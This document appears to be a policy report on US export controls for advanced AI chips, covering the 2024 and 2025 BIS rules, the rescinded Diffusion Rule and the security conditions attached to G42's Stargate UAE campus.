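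Foreign trust is the hardest problem to solve with engineering. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that knowing a chip's location is of little use without knowing who controls the server, and that finding this out requires other governments' help. Unlike a BIS visit, a timed reply can work without the host government's help, but buyers may not want hardware that reports its location to the US government. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip and cited American proposals for tracking. Other governments could become suspicious too and buy Chinese chips instead. CAIS Action Fund counters that broad export restrictions also push buyers towards Chinese chips, and that location checks would let BIS approve more sales.

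### Selling verifiable chips more freely

That answer depends on the US government giving buyers something in return. In October 2023 BIS invited proposals for exempting chips with built-in limits on training large models. CNAS later recommended that the Commerce Department define security features and promise that new restrictions would not apply to chips that had them. This would give chip designers a commercial reason to develop the features.

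Burga describes how a smuggler could exploit an exception in the January 2025 Diffusion Rule, which let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. This equals about 1,700 H100s, which Burga values at $42.5 million. Setting up a shell company can cost a few thousand dollars, so the smuggler could create several and use the full allowance for each.

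Under the proposal, the limit for chips without a new "High Security" certificate would fall to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, in higher-risk countries. A smuggler who wanted 2,000 uncertified H100s would then need ten shell companies instead of two. Certified chips would keep the old limit. To earn the certificate, the exporter would have to show either that it and BIS could regularly check, for example every month, that the chips had not moved to a forbidden country, or that the chips would become much less useful if moved there. The protection would also have to be costly to remove from each chip.

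This would make smuggling harder but not prevent it, since ten shell companies still cost little compared with 2,000 chips. Burga argues that the plan carries little risk because, even if someone defeats the security features, buyers can get no more chips than the exception already allowed. He would not use the scheme to sell more chips to China or Russia, whose governments have the means to break such protections.

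Burga's list of higher-risk destinations includes India by name. It also covered the UAE, because the UAE was then in Country Group D:4. The government has since abandoned the Diffusion Rule, so the exception is no longer a practical starting point. However, BIS could attach similar terms to licences or approvals of particular data centres.

Such an offer would be more valuable to some countries than others. A buyer that needs a licence, as most companies in the UAE still do, could accept location checks in return for quicker approval or more chips. An Indian company that needs no licence would face a new condition on chips it can already buy, so Washington would have to offer a different benefit or impose the rule.

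## Approving data centres in advance: the 2024 and 2025 US rules

In October 2024, BIS created a way to approve data-centre operators in advance as "validated end-users". Suppliers could ship chips to an approved operator without a licence for each sale, and the operator accepted closer supervision in return. Three months later, the Diffusion Rule made this approval the main way for buyers in most of the world to get large numbers of chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with it, but its later arrangements for the UAE also offer easier access to chips in return for closer supervision.

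### The case for trusting a few large sites

An ordinary licence decision covers one sale. BIS bases it largely on documents and may never see the chips after they arrive. For an advance approval, BIS looks closely at the operator's owners, physical security and customers, and can then return regularly to check them.

Advance approval suits large data centres because they are hard to hide. A site with 50,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as a small city, and its substation and cooling plant are visible in satellite images. BIS's dozen or so export control officers abroad could have inspected ten such sites twice a year, but could not have tracked the same 500,000 chips through hundreds of separate sales. Inspectors would also expect to find the servers running, so replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case would not fool them for long.

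A data centre operator has to keep buying chips to stay in business, because newer chips soon make older ones uncompetitive. The threat of losing future supplies therefore matters much more to a company that plans to be operating in ten years than to a front company that can close after one large order.

Approval can also come with conditions on who rents the chips. Even before the EAR required a licence for remote access, BIS could approve a data centre on the condition that it limit what it rents to Chinese customers, and could ask for a customer list to check.

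### What Washington gives up

Putting so many chips in one place gives the host government some power over the United States. American companies with billions of dollars' worth of equipment in a country have a strong interest in good relations with its rulers, and will probably lobby Washington to keep allowing chip exports there. The host could also threaten to take over the site or cut off its electricity. The Diffusion Rule required approved operators to have procedures for preventing the seizure of chips, but those procedures are unlikely to stop a determined government.

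If BIS revokes an approval, new shipments stop, but the chips already installed are hard to take back and can keep working for years. Something similar happened in China, where BIS had approved some chip factories under an older version of the programme. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the approvals of plants owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. The plants then needed licences for new American equipment but kept what they had. An AI data centre would be affected sooner, since its chips go out of date faster than a factory's machines, but an operator with 300,000 chips could still train and run powerful models in the meantime.

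Buyers who find the conditions too strict may turn to Chinese suppliers. Chinese chipmakers probably had few comparable chips to spare for the Gulf or India in 2024 and 2025, since Chinese companies were paying well above the manufacturer's price for some smuggled Nvidia chips. But China's supply may grow, and a country that builds its data centres around Huawei's chips and software would find it expensive to switch back.

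Advance approval also depends on choosing the right operators. Nvidia's partnership with Megaspeed, whose ownership is still under investigation, illustrates the risk. A government committee with access to intelligence reports should vet operators better than a chip company that wants the sale. But if the committee approves the wrong operator, that operator could receive tens of thousands of chips before anyone finds out. Advance approval is probably more useful against smuggling than against a host government that changes its mind.

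### The October 2024 programme

The programme, set out in the Federal Register (2024), was open to data centres in any country whose buyers needed a licence for advanced chips, except those in Country Group D:5. The UAE was therefore eligible, but India was not, because Indian buyers did not need a licence. An operator could apply, or a supplier could apply on its behalf, and a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed the application.

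The host government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. The committee considered the country's export controls too, so it could reject a well-run company because of the host government.

Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and disclose any ties to armed forces or to companies on US blacklists. They had to describe their guards, cybersecurity and staff access, explain how much computing power each use required, and show how they would keep Chinese equipment out of the data centre. BIS then sent successful applicants a letter that listed the goods they could receive and set conditions adapted to the risk. For example, BIS could limit the computing power that the operator provided to companies or countries of concern.

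An approved operator had to report every six months how many chips it held, when they had arrived, how it was using them and who its customers were. US officials could inspect the site and its records. The operator could move chips between its approved sites but needed separate permission to transfer them to another company. If Megaspeed had been in the programme, BIS would have received a chip count and a customer list twice a year. A dishonest operator could falsify both, but it would be lying directly to the US government, which could compare the reports with suppliers' records.

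It is unclear whether BIS ever approved a data centre. The list of validated end-users it published with the rule included no data centres, as expected on the programme's first day. In the Federal Register notice, BIS predicted only about ten applications. It rewrote the programme in January 2025, little more than three months after it began.

### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced on 13 January 2025, required a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide, with some exceptions. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025) compared it to the rationing system that the Allied Powers adopted in the First World War.

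Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could go on buying almost freely. Companies in China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries could expect a refusal. BIS put all other countries in a middle tier and limited the total computing power it would license for each.

Both the UAE and India fell into the middle tier, along with American allies such as Poland and Israel. The new rule changed less for the UAE, which already needed licences. India had been able to buy chips freely since the controls began, and it complained about the new rule, under which its place in A:5 did not help it.

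In the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration said it wanted other countries to use American AI technology, but wanted the most advanced models to be trained in the United States and closely allied countries. It presented the rule as a way to make large purchases by trusted companies easier while preventing smuggling.

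### What the country cap allowed

For middle-tier countries, BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The cap was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

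Assuming that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, they would use:

50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 70,000 kilowatts, or 70 megawatts

That is one fairly large data centre for an entire country over three years. The UAE campus announced in May 2025 has a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about 70 times as much.

The cap measured computing power, so a country that bought newer, faster chips could buy fewer of them, only about 22,000 in the case of the B200. American companies could keep adding as many chips as they liked.

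A government could double its country's cap by reaching an agreement with Washington on matters such as export controls and technology security. Chips that arrived before 2025 and the small orders that needed no licence did not count towards the cap. For those orders, BIS counted a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer, so a smuggler using several shell companies would have had to hide the links between them.

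### Universal and national approvals

Chips for validated end-users did not count towards the country cap either. The Diffusion Rule created two forms of validated end-user approval. A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured countries could apply for universal approval, which let it build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. National approval was open to more companies, including those from the UAE and India, but each approval covered only one country.

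A company with universal approval had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the favoured countries. It could put no more than 7% in any one other country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

An American cloud company with 1 million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them in middle-tier countries, but no more than 70,000 each in the UAE and India. To put 320,000 in the UAE, it would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide. How much an American company could build in the Gulf would therefore have depended on how much it built elsewhere.

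National approval instead limited each approved company to a set amount of computing power per country, which rose over time. The rule's text, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set the limit for early 2025 at a total processing performance (TPP) of 633 million, or about 40,000 H100s. The limit would have risen to about 100,000 H100s in late 2025, then to 270,000 a year later and finally to 320,000 in 2027.

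The table compares the routes open to a buyer in a middle-tier country, using the same assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Route | Who shares the limit | Limit in H100s | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | One company, each year | 1,700 | 2.4 megawatts |
| Ordinary licences | The whole country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | 70 megawatts |
| Ordinary licences with a government agreement | The whole country, 2025–2027 | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
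| National approval | One company in one country, by 2027 | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| Universal approval | One company in one country | 7% of its worldwide total | Depends on the company |

The country cap did not really limit how many chips a country could have. A single company with national approval could eventually have installed more than six times as many chips as all ordinary licence holders combined. Three such companies in the UAE could have had 960,000 H100s, which would use more than 1.3 gigawatts. The cap would mainly have made anyone with large plans apply for approval, which BIS could refuse.

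The rule is less clear about how much the host government could hold up a national approval. One passage says that BIS "may" seek assurances from that government first, while another makes companies eligible only if the US and host governments have an arrangement. If either government ended the arrangement, BIS could revoke the approval.

### The conditions for approved operators

BIS left most of the security details in the 2024 programme to individual approvals, but the Diffusion Rule set a long list of common requirements. Data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The main server area could not have windows. The site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes.

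Operators had to vet everyone with access to the building or its systems. They were not supposed to hire anyone who had worked for China's government, armed forces or intelligence services for jobs with unescorted access. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra checks. Large American cloud companies already ran data centres to similar standards for the US government, so they would have found these conditions easier to meet than a new operator in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai would.

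Several conditions dealt with diversion. The operator and chip supplier had to plan a secure delivery, track who held the chips along the way and check them on arrival. They had to report any theft or loss within 30 days. These requirements would have covered chips in transit, when location checks do not work. Applicants for national approval also had to explain how they would confirm that chips had not left the country. AGORA's copy of the rule gives timed replies from nearby secure servers as an example of how to do this.

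Approved operators had to disclose Chinese investment above a small threshold and show that they did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. If an operator lied, enforcing these conditions would still have depended on BIS discovering the true owner.

The rule also barred operators from using the chips to train the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) in middle-tier countries, and from renting chips to companies from those countries for this purpose. For the time being, the restriction applied to models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train and were more capable than the best open models. Adapting an existing model was allowed if it took no more than a quarter of the computation used to train the original.

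Renting chips to run existing models remained legal, even for many Chinese customers. The White House said companies in countries of concern could still have access for general purposes such as banking and telecommunications. A data centre in the UAE could therefore have served a Chinese bank and still met the conditions of its approval.

### What the rescission left in force

Companies had 120 days to prepare for most of the rule and a year for some of its security conditions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advanced Compute Resources*. The first deadline was 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in the Bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was rescinding the rule.

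The announcement said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement but gave no date for either. It also issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, so it evidently regarded Chinese competition as a problem.

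The press release did not itself repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the text of the EAR had not changed, because BIS had not published a formal notice. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) described the announcement as a signal that the department intended to rescind the rule. It also warned that other guidance issued the same day might create new licence requirements for some AI-related business.

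Exporters still legally needed a licence or an exception to send H100s to India, but they could ship them as before because BIS had said it would not enforce the requirement. They were relying on an instruction to officials, which BIS could have withdrawn much more quickly than it could write a new regulation.

Non-enforcement also made it unclear whether sales to the UAE still needed a licence. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had replaced the 2023 licence requirement, which covered the UAE, with a worldwide one. If BIS enforced no part of the Diffusion Rule, it was hard to identify a provision that still required a licence for an ordinary sale of H100s to Abu Dhabi.

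BIS evidently did not mean to exempt such sales from licensing, and it continued to license chips for the UAE. The doubts about foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies come from the same rewriting. BIS may have intended the older requirement to apply all along, but a seller reading the regulations in June 2025 could reasonably have been confused.

The status of the validated end-user programme was similarly unclear. BIS had created it in a separate rule, which the announcement did not rescind. But the regulations now described universal and national approvals, with quotas from a rule that BIS had abandoned. An operator would have struggled to tell which version to apply under.

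On 19 November 2026, 18 months after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and restored the older licence requirements for countries such as those in D:4. But BIS kept two parts, as Morrison Foerster explain. One is an exception that lets manufacturers ship chips without a licence for development, production and storage if the final customers are outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. An H200 made in Taiwan therefore remains under US jurisdiction wherever it is going, so BIS can extend the licence requirement to another country by naming it.

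## The UAE campus and its security conditions

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Trump administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. US officials had long worried about G42, the Emirati company in charge of building the campus, because of its links to China. The US government now allows G42 to have advanced American chips if it protects them, but has published little about how G42 must protect them.

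### G42 and its links to China

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, runs its cloud business through its subsidiary Core42 and develops its data centres through another, Khazna. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. BIS normally relies on a host government to help monitor a data-centre operator, but in this case a senior member of that government chairs the operator.

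Four American researchers visited the UAE in late 2024 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Their report, *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, says US security officials had criticised G42's ties to Chinese military and intelligence companies and the past affiliations of its chief executive, Peng Xiao. G42 also owned shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, and had Huawei equipment in its data centres. It had reportedly absorbed much of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company that took part in covert surveillance of journalists and human rights activists.

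G42 began cutting these ties before Microsoft invested in it. A G42 representative told CSIS that the company sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese firms in November 2023. G42 also says it scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good part of its value.

The share sales may have changed little. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees. Removing the hardware matters more for data-centre security, and the evidence for it is better. Microsoft officials told CSIS that their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. Microsoft had an interest in saying so, but lying to Washington about it would have been a large risk.

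Other Emirati companies kept working with China. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 to make its networks, including data centres, more energy-efficient. Emirati officials told CSIS that they were separating from China only in sensitive technology, which one official called "that isolated part of our economy".

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which despite its name is between the companies rather than governments. Microsoft (2024) called it binding and said the companies had developed it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

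Microsoft says the agreement covers cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and must ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or armed forces. Microsoft has not published the text.

A contract between companies leaves much of the enforcement to Microsoft. BIS can act directly only when a breach also violates a licence or the EAR. Microsoft has mixed incentives. It owns part of G42 and plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, so a public dispute would be expensive. But it also needs export licences for data centres in many other countries, and hiding a serious breach would put those licences at risk.

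### What the governments agreed in May 2025

The campus is part of a government framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. It will cover 10 square miles and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department says the site will let American companies serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 km of it.

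The first gigawatt is a project called Stargate UAE. AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, which carries a G42 press release, says G42 is building it for OpenAI in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the cost at $30 billion.

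In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres. The White House said in May 2025 that these would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. At $30 billion per gigawatt, matching the full 5 gigawatts would cost about $150 billion. The investment partly answers the complaint that the deal moves computing power out of the United States, but it does not protect the chips in Abu Dhabi.

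The Commerce Department says the campus's computing power is for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and "approved cloud service providers". This limits who can run the cloud services but is less clear about who can rent from them. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said Stargate UAE would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to advanced AI models. Many of the final users will therefore be Emirati, and some could be foreign companies with offices in the UAE.

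A preliminary agreement would have allowed the UAE about 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, according to *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026). Reuters reported at the time that a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a 1-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that rate, the full campus would take five years to fill.

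### The licences granted before July 2026

The licences came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. By early November 2025 G42 was still waiting for its first licence under the framework, and Brad Smith said Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE before it received its own approval (Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025)).

The table lists the approvals that Microsoft and the Commerce Department have made public. Microsoft gives its totals in A100-equivalents. The A100 is an older Nvidia chip, about a third as fast as the H100. The last column converts all the figures to H100-equivalents using the chips' speeds on 8-bit numbers.

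| Approved | Recipient | Amount | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the Biden administration | Microsoft | 21,500 A100-equivalents | 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100-equivalents, as GB300s | 19,000 |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | 88,000 |

Microsoft's September licence covered the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, or about 7,500 GB300s. G42's later licence allowed more than four times as much computing power.

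The GB300 was Nvidia's most advanced chip at the time, according to The Edge Singapore. A year earlier, a G42 executive had told CSIS that he would support giving American companies exclusive access to the newest chips for a period such as six months. The Commerce Department announced no such delay.

Microsoft says its September licences required "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but does not list them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for G42 and says BIS will monitor compliance. It also says BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", so some details may not have been settled when the department announced the approval. The Middle East Institute, which favours the deal, urged the department to publish the requirements so that other companies would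 know what to build.

At the institute's rate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. The campus's first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000. The other 65,000 or so could come under the July 2026 rule that lets approved Emirati companies buy chips without a licence, or under licences that haven't been announced because US law keeps most licensing information confidential.

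### How the chips are protected

G42 says its American chips will run in its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security controls and procedures it developed under the guidance of both governments. Core42 was already preparing for such conditions in 2024. When it announced its first Nvidia deployment that October, its executive Talal Al Kaissi told The National (2024) that the company had "invested heavily" in compliance over the previous eight to 12 months.

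The table sets out what is publicly known about each protection. The last column is partly inference, since the licence terms are secret.

| Protection | What is known | Basis | Who can probably check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Controlled access to buildings and equipment | Outline published by G42 | Site operator and BIS |
| Staff vetting | Screening before anyone gets access | Outline published by G42 | Site operator and BIS |
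| Customer screening | Identity checks, and limits on which cloud providers may operate | Published government commitment | Cloud provider, and US officials if they get its records |
| Encryption keys | "Military-grade" encryption, but not who holds the keys | Press reports | Cloud provider |
| Model weights | No specific public commitment | None | Model developer and cloud provider |
| Logging | Continuous monitoring and records of use | Outline published by G42 | G42, and US officials if it shares the logs |
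| Outside audits | US defence contractors test Microsoft-operated sites | Press reports | Microsoft and the auditors |
| US inspections | Licence terms include inspections, and BIS monitors compliance | G42 documents and a Commerce statement | BIS |
| Location and usage tracking | Continuous checks on where chips are and how customers use them | Promised by G42 | Depends on the final design |

G42's published outline could describe most well-run commercial data centres. The CSIS researchers toured a data centre that G42 built for Microsoft, and both companies told them its security matched normal American commercial standards. The researchers found nothing to contradict this, but doubted that such standards would keep out a determined foreign intelligence service.

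G42 told CSIS that it had voluntarily adopted more than 100 security controls from a catalogue published by NIST, the US standards agency. FedRAMP High, the standard that the Diffusion Rule would have imposed, uses about 400 controls from the same catalogue. G42 may have added more since, and the number is a poor measure of how well they work. But G42's claim to follow the catalogue's "principles" is weaker evidence than an outside assessor's certificate would be.

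#### Staff and customers

Good guards and locked doors should prevent most physical smuggling, particularly of heavy GB300 racks. An employee who misuses a password is harder to stop. G42 says it screens staff, but it doesn't say whether it excludes people who have worked for the Chinese state, as the Diffusion Rule would have required for some posts. It also doesn't say whether American officials can reject someone.

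A hostile customer could rent computing power through a front company without needing an accomplice on the staff. G42 told CSIS that it looks especially closely at customers who train the most advanced models. That is sensible, because those customers use the most computing power, but several small tenants could still be working for one company. The cloud provider sees each tenant's payments and use, so it is better placed than BIS to notice a pattern.

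#### Keys and model weights

Encryption protects stored data only from people who do not have the key. A G42 technician who steals a disk cannot read the data if an American cloud provider holds the keys outside the UAE, but might need only a colleague's help if G42 holds them. Neither G42 nor its American partners have said publicly who will hold the keys at Stargate UAE.

Model weights are harder to protect, because a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. In May 2024 Microsoft told Reuters it was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate area inside the data centre with tighter limits on who could enter. Newer Nvidia chips can also keep a model encrypted until it reaches the chip. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to use protections like these in Abu Dhabi, since someone who copied its weights could run its models without paying. Theft of the weights would also concern the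 US government, but no published condition requires these protections.

#### Logs, audits and inspections

Logs can show who used a chip, when and for how long, but an operator that controls its own logs can alter them. Sending copies straight to an auditor or the US government would reduce this risk. G42 plans something similar, a "common operating picture" that would show where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are doing. It also wants to use cryptography to track the work the chips do.

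The system is still mostly a plan. G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" it and said it would create channels for regulators, but did not say whether US officials would see the data continuously or only on request. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. At least the location part is realistic, because Nvidia's signed location reports already work on Blackwell chips such as the GB300.

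Outsiders have little chance to examine the controls. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tests cloud companies to rate them, but its *ClusterMAX 2.0* says that Core42's compliance restrictions prevented the firm from testing the UAE sites. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that Core42 does turn people away, but it also means the best evidence about security comes from companies that want more chips and from officials who approved them.

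BIS inspections are the most important check that does not depend on G42's own systems. CSIS saw G42 documents that list inspections, record-keeping and reports of non-compliance among the licence requirements. No public account gives the number of inspections or specifies whether they can be unannounced. BIS needs Emirati co-operation to carry them out, but a refusal would be obvious, and BIS could respond by stopping further chip shipments.

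### Construction and the war with Iran

Work on Stargate UAE began in 2025. In June 2026, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase would be operational by the end of the year. On 8 December, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, were complete. Engineers are now starting to test the buildings' power, cooling and other systems, and G42 is preparing to start the next phase (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

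The two buildings have a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity and 4% of the whole campus's. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, has put the remaining 96% in doubt, at least in its original form. After American and Israeli air strikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

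Iran's armed forces also threatened the campus directly in April, when they released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two of Reuters' sources confirmed the site's location, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

Construction continued, with measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, according to *Gulf data centre projects press ahead despite war risks* in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). But six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with added protection, while the rest would probably go to several sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, air defences and equipment to jam drones.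 They might put the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains.

G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that it continuously reviews the project's details. This does not really contradict the report, because the first phase could be on schedule while planners revise the others.

Splitting the campus into several sites would make one attack less damaging, but inspections would take more work because BIS would have to visit more sites and chips would travel between them more often. Four sites of 1 gigawatt each would still be hard to hide, even underground. The plan to house military data is a bigger complication, because the UAE might not want American inspectors in those buildings. A missile strike would also make chips harder to count, since a dishonest operator could report stolen ones as destroyed.

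### Fears of leakage and dependence

CSIS researcher Georgia Adamson urged caution shortly before the campus announcement, in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025). She noted that 140 senior Emirati officials had visited China that February to discuss investment, including in new technologies. She argued that the UAE was keeping its options open and that Washington should not give up its leverage too quickly. She wanted every shipment to come with regular reporting, staff vetting and customer checks, and BIS to have enough money to enforce them.

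The government has adopted much of this list, at least formally. The public can't judge how strict the conditions are, and trade with China is not itself evidence that chips will be diverted there. Adamson's stronger point is that Washington has the most leverage before it approves a shipment. It therefore makes sense to approve chips in stages and check each batch before allowing the next. The first licences were small enough to allow this, though that may not have been deliberate.

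Other critics doubt the administration's motives. G42 helped to found MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also heads. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used a digital currency issued by a Trump-linked company to make a $2 billion investment. This makes the secrecy about the conditions of the chip approvals harder to defend, though it does not show that the approvals were a favour.

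G42 responds that it has already done more than Washington asked. One of its executives told CSIS that compliance costs were driving customers to less careful competitors, and another described the company as "just collateral damage" in America's rivalry with China. Brad Smith said G42 had made "enormous progress" in setting up systems to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. Smith sits on G42's board, so he is not neutral, but he also knows its systems better than most outsiders do.

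US officials evidently accepted the argument. When BIS relaxed the rules for the UAE in July 2026, its stated reasons included the country's commitments to protect sensitive American technology (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)).

The Commerce Department also says that exporting American AI technology promotes "continued American AI dominance". Microsoft officials similarly told CSIS that once the UAE had built its services around American chips and software, changing to Huawei would be too difficult. The CSIS researchers were sceptical, because companies with enough engineers can change suppliers. G42 already uses chips from several companies and wants its customers to be able to move between them. But the suppliers that CSIS names, Nvidia, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are all American, so for now using several suppliers protects G42 more from a shortage at one company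 than from a US government decision.

Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS that they were willing to separate from China in AI mainly because American technology was better. Their commitment could therefore weaken if Chinese chips caught up or if Washington became an unreliable supplier. Huawei was already citing the slow approvals of 2024 as evidence that Washington was unreliable.

The United States also depends on the UAE, since OpenAI and other American companies will have expensive equipment there and Iran has shown that it can hit data centres in the country. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who says the chip deals rest on agreements between governments and should survive the turmoil at Nvidia. These agreements make the supply of chips more stable, but they also mean that BIS could not punish a serious breach by G42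 without straining relations with a close military partner.

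## The July 2026 rule that lifted licences for named UAE buyers

On 10 July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to the UAE government, G42 and eight American companies operating in the UAE. Sales to other buyers in the country still need a licence. G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or BIS approves it again.

Besides chips, the rule makes it easier to sell drones, satellites and some military equipment to the UAE. It took effect when BIS filed it for public inspection and appeared in print four days later, according to Global Sanctions' *US eases UAE export controls* (2026).

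### How the UAE joined A:5 without free access to chips

BIS took the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missile technology) and put it in A:5. On its own, this would have ended the chip licence requirement for most buyers and put Emirati companies in the same position as Indian ones. BIS was enforcing that requirement only for countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6.

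BIS prevented this in two ways. For weaker restricted chips, classified as 3A090.b, it rewrote the regulation to name the UAE. For the strongest chips, such as the H100 and GB300, it left the text unchanged. The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement was still in the EAR, and BIS announced that it would enforce this requirement for the UAE, as the law firm Covington explains. BIS had previously told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

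The exemption applies only when "the ultimate consignee and all end users" are on a new list of approved entities published in the Federal Register. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the shipment.

A:5 countries also normally qualify for Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), a licence exception for many sensitive goods, including some military items. Sellers who use it must meet notice and record-keeping conditions. BIS also limited STA in the UAE to listed buyers, so A:5 membership helps an ordinary Emirati company much less than an ordinary Indian or German one.

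The whole country benefits from leaving D:3 and D:4. Before July, for instance, a company could not use the licence exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile-technology controls at an Emirati defence fair. BIS has also lifted restrictions on American support for the UAE's drone programmes.

### Who is on the list

| Approved buyers | Chips without a licence | STA | Expiry date |
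|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

BIS's government category excludes state-owned companies, government contractors and organisations that receive government grants. The defence ministry can therefore buy AI servers without a licence, but the state-owned telecoms company e& can't.

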